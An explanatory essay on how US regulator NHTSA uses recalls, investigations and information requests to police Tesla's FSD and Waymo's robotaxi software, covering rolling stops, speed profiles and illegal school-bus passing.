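On October 20, 2020, Tesla gave a small group of FSD testers software that could pass a stop sign without halting. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22V-037* (2022), which contains Tesla's own account, lists seven conditions for a "rolling stop":

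1. The driver's FSD profile settings allowed it.
2. The car was approaching an all-way stop, where every road has a stop sign.
3. It was travelling below 5.6 mph, about jogging pace.
4. It detected no relevant moving cars near the junction.
5. It detected no relevant pedestrians or cyclists there.
6. It had a clear enough view.
7. Every road into the junction had a speed limit of 30 mph or less.

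If any condition was not met, the car came to a complete stop. According to InsideEVs, drivers could at one point choose between profiles called Chill, Average and Assertive, and the last two allowed rolling stops.

The conditions made the manoeuvre less dangerous, but three depended on what the car could detect. A full stop gives the software and the person supervising it more time to detect a cyclist the cameras missed at first.

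NHTSA met Tesla about the setting on January 10 and 19, 2022, and Tesla decided on a recall the next day. The recall covered 53,822 vehicles, and Tesla planned to disable the setting through an update sent from early February. Tesla knew of no crashes or injuries related to the setting. Its chief executive, Elon Musk, insisted that "there were no safety issues", because the car slowed to about 2 mph and continued only with a clear view (Claims Journal's *Tesla Recalls Nearly 54,000 Vehicles That May Disobey Stop Signs* (2022)).

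Pressure from the regulator is the most plausible explanation for the recall, although Tesla's customer page, *Update Vehicle Firmware to Disable FSD Beta “Rolling Stop” Functionality*, describes it as proactive. Tesla had kept the setting for 15 months and gave it up ten days after the first meeting, while its chief executive was still defending it.

### The powers behind a "voluntary" recall

Car makers in the United States certify their own vehicles and don't need NHTSA's approval before selling a car or changing its software. But federal law requires them to recall a vehicle and fix it for free if a defect creates an unreasonable risk of accidents. If a company refuses, NHTSA can investigate, order a recall and defend the order in court. Both sides usually prefer to settle earlier, so companies file most recalls themselves.

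NHTSA can act before a crash happens, as the rolling-stop recall shows. It needs information to act, and a standing order from 2021 requires companies to report certain crashes involving automated driving or driver assistance. In January 2026, a Waymo car struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. Waymo told NHTSA the same day and filed the required report five days later. NHTSA then opened an investigation.

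The agency can also demand a company's internal records. In *Information Request ID PE25012-01* (2025), it asked Tesla for a timeline of every relevant crash, starting 30 seconds before the first traffic violation. For each related software change, Tesla had to state whether it would file a recall and, if not, give its technical or legal reasons. Failing to answer fully can cost a company up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million.

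Traffic law makes the agency's job easier because it already defines much of correct driving. All 50 states require drivers to stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign out, according to CBS News' *Waymo recalls more than 3,000 vehicles over faulty software*, and a camera can show whether a car stopped. By contrast, the New Mexico judge declined to alter Meta's algorithms partly because the state's requests were vague.

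### Tesla's later driving profiles

After Tesla removed the rolling stop, its cars still did not always stop completely. In February 2023 Tesla recalled all 362,758 vehicles with the test version of FSD. Fortune (2023) reports that the problems included speeding, going straight on from turn-only lanes and failing to come to a complete stop. The first recall had removed a rule that Tesla wrote deliberately. Software can also break the law because it misreads a junction or has learned from lawbreaking drivers, and engineers cannot correct these faults by switching off a setting.

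In October 2025 Tesla introduced a profile called Sloth and brought back one called Mad Max. Its manual, *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, now describes five:

| Profile | How the car drives |
|---|---|
| Sloth | Under the speed limit |
| Chill | In slower lanes, with few lane changes |
| Standard | At normal speed, matching the traffic |
| Hurry | Faster, with more lane changes |
| Mad Max | Faster than Hurry, with frequent lane changes |

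Tessie's *Version 2025.32.8.20*, a copy of Tesla's release notes, explains that more assertive profiles have higher maximum speeds. Drivers had used the scroll wheel to adjust the maximum precisely, but it now switched between profiles. *Tesla's FSD no longer lets drivers set their own speed*, a Larry's World review, found that only the Sloth profile stayed within the speed limit and that Standard drove fast enough to get a ticket.

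NHTSA asked Tesla about Mad Max that month, but stressed that the person behind the wheel "is fully responsible" for obeying traffic laws (Carrier Management, 2025). No recall of the profiles appears to have followed. By January 2026, Tesla was starting new owners on a slower setting, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Is Making FSD Drive Slower on Purpose for New Owners* (2026). The manual lists Sloth as the default, but drivers can change it with the scroll wheel, and the car saves their choice.

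A speed limit is as clear as a stop sign, so the clarity of the law cannot explain why Tesla lost one setting and kept the other. Habit may explain it better, since ordinary cars can exceed the limit and regulators have long allowed cruise control that drivers can set above it. Tesla can argue that choosing a profile is similar, but this argument is weaker for the Standard profile, because a driver who picks it has asked for normal driving, not a particular speed.

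Tesla cannot use the same argument for its Robotaxis when they drive themselves, because there is no driver to hold responsible for their speed. In October 2026 NHTSA began evaluating a petition which alleges that the Robotaxis speed in active school zones (*Exceeds posted speed limits in active school zones* (2026)). The petition covers about 1,000 vehicles, and its evidence is three links to video footage. NHTSA lists no crashes and has not yet decided whether to investigate.

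### The investigation into FSD's traffic violations

NHTSA opened a broader investigation on October 7, 2025, covering about 2.9 million Teslas. *Traffic safety violations while Full Self Driving ("FSD") is engaged* (2025) lists 58 reports, including 14 crashes and 23 injuries. Most of the reports describe cars running red lights or entering oncoming lanes. Several of the red-light incidents happened at the same junction in Joppa, Maryland, which suggested a repeatable fault. NHTSA understood that Tesla had since dealt with the problem there.

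Tesla says the driver must pay attention at all times and remains responsible. NHTSA accepts this description of the system but is examining whether FSD gives drivers enough warning to step in. A driver who sees the car waiting at a red light has little reason to expect it to move, and may have only a moment to brake when it does.

By December the agency had 80 relevant complaints and reports. It set a deadline of January 19, 2026, for Tesla's records. In a letter a week before the deadline, Tesla (2026) asked for five more weeks to answer one question because its keyword search had left 8,313 records to check by hand, at about 300 a day. It also objected to receiving three large requests in quick succession.

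The investigation does not appear to have led to a recall by early December 2026, and deaths have continued. Lambert (2026) reports in *A Tesla ran a stop sign and killed a man* that a Model 3 with its driver assistance on killed an 82-year-old in New Jersey. Hill and Parkinson (2026) report in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* that federal records revealed three more fatal crashes in November with Autopilot (Tesla's simpler system) or FSD reportedly engaged. These reports do not establish that the software caused the crashes, and they give no crash rate per mile to compare with other cars.

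In October 2024 NHTSA began investigating how Tesla's FSD performs in glare, fog and other poor visibility, and later upgraded the investigation after identifying nine crashes, one of them fatal. Tesla had updated the software, but the update might have prevented only three of the nine crashes, according to CBT News' *NHTSA escalates Tesla FSD investigation after additional crashes*.

### Waymo and the school buses

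Waymo's best-known recall resulted from a conflict between two rules. Its cars were supposed to stop for school buses that were loading or unloading children, but also to keep out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses.

In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo says that a software release dated August 20, 2025, changed how its cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, some cars stopped for a bus, calculated that they were blocking it, and drove on while its lights were still flashing. Waymo attributes the fault to this change and does not mention its effort to make the cars more assertive.

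The first known case occurred on September 22, soon after Waymo widely installed the release. NHTSA opened an investigation on October 17, after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company updated every affected car between November 5 and 17. By then its cars had received 12 citations for the behaviour. Waymo filed the recall, covering 3,067 vehicles, on December 10.

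The update made cars put staying stopped for the bus ahead of getting out of the way. Waymo had started installing it before deciding on a recall, and the police, the press and a federal agency were already asking questions, so the recall power was only one possible reason for the change.

The school district in Austin, Texas, where many of the incidents took place, wrote that the updates were "clearly not working as intended" (Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*). It also wanted Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

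A later incident had a different cause. On January 12, 2026, a Waymo car in Austin stopped for a bus and sent a remote worker in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The worker answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while its stop arms were still out. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by federal accident investigators, adds that five other vehicles also passed the bus. The Waymo had been the first to stop. Reordering the software's priorities could not have prevented this mistake, but a rule that the car stays stopped whenever its cameras detect a stop arm might have.

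On November 6, 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to check whether the fix was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the update (Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations*, 2026). Waymo replied that its cars had received no school bus citations since March (St-Pierre, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo*, 2026).

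The fix may still have helped. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months before the update, and nearly a year passed between the update and the new inquiry. If there were 100 incidents, with 40 in those two months and 60 over the next nine months of school, the rate would have fallen from 20 a month to about 7. But if NHTSA's count stopped in January, the same 60 incidents would mean that the rate had risen. Outsiders cannot tell whether the rate fell or rose, because the agency marked the total as confidential, according to Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the* (2026).

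Waymo has dealt with other faults by limiting where its cars go. In May 2026 it filed a recall because cars on faster roads might slow for a flooded lane but not stop (NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026)). It restricted driving in bad weather while it worked on a permanent remedy. After another recall, over cars that could enter closed freeway construction zones, NHTSA recorded that Waymo had restricted freeway driving. Such limits take effect quickly, and Waymo can impose them before engineers have solved the problem.

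### Crash rates and the cost of caution

Waymo's defenders can point to its crash record. When it announced the school bus recall, the company claimed 12 times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) gives similar figures. Over 56.7 million miles without a driver, Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than estimated for human drivers in the same areas, and 85% fewer crashes that caused serious injury or death.

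The researchers worked for Waymo, and estimates for human drivers are uncertain because people don't report every crash, but the differences are too large for modest errors to explain. The evidence on deaths is much weaker, since at the US rate of about 1.3 deaths per 100 million miles, human drivers would cause fewer than one death over that distance. The comparison also leaves out violations that hurt nobody, so Waymo's cars could regularly pass school buses illegally without affecting these figures.

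If robotaxis are safer than people, a rule that makes them too cautious could cause more injuries than it prevents. Suppose human drivers have four injury crashes per million miles and a robotaxi has one. A stricter rule cuts the robotaxi's rate to 0.5 but makes its trips slower, so some passengers go back to driving. If human drivers take over more than about 14% of the robotaxi's miles, total injury crashes rise. Needless braking can also cause rear-end collisions.

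This is a serious objection to rules that make cars stop in all uncertain situations, and to keeping robotaxis off freeways for long. It is a weak objection to making them stop for school buses, because stopping delays a passenger by perhaps a minute and protects children crossing the road.

### Late action and company data

NHTSA usually acts after the software is already on the road. Tesla's cars could roll through stop signs for 15 months before the recall, and Waymo introduced its school bus fault in an ordinary update. Requiring approval for every update would catch some faults earlier, but it would also delay repairs such as Waymo's school bus fix, which the company installed within weeks of finding the cause.

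NHTSA also depends on the companies for most of its evidence. Tesla searches its own records for violations, and Waymo works out which of its cars a fault affects. Companies must report crashes, but this requirement doesn't cover a car that passes a school bus without hitting anyone. NHTSA learned of the first Waymo case from the media, and most of the complaints about FSD came from the public.

NHTSA's capacity to check what companies send has probably shrunk. Reuters reported in 2025 that the agency was set to lose more than a quarter of its employees, mostly through a federal programme that paid staff to leave. In June 2025, the agency relaxed its crash-reporting order. Companies now have five days instead of one to report the most serious crashes, and they no longer have to report some minor crashes involving driver assistance such as FSD.

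Some critics also consider NHTSA too passive. Senator Markey's office published a letter calling the agency's response to reports of FSD failing at railway crossings "deeply insufficient". NHTSA has since included crossings in its investigation of Tesla.

NHTSA could make its recalls easier to judge by requiring companies to report known violations and miles driven each month, before and after each fix, and by publishing the figures. Companies may object that the figures reveal how much business they do. Publishing a rate per million miles instead would avoid most of that problem and show whether Waymo's cars now illegally pass stopped school buses less often.
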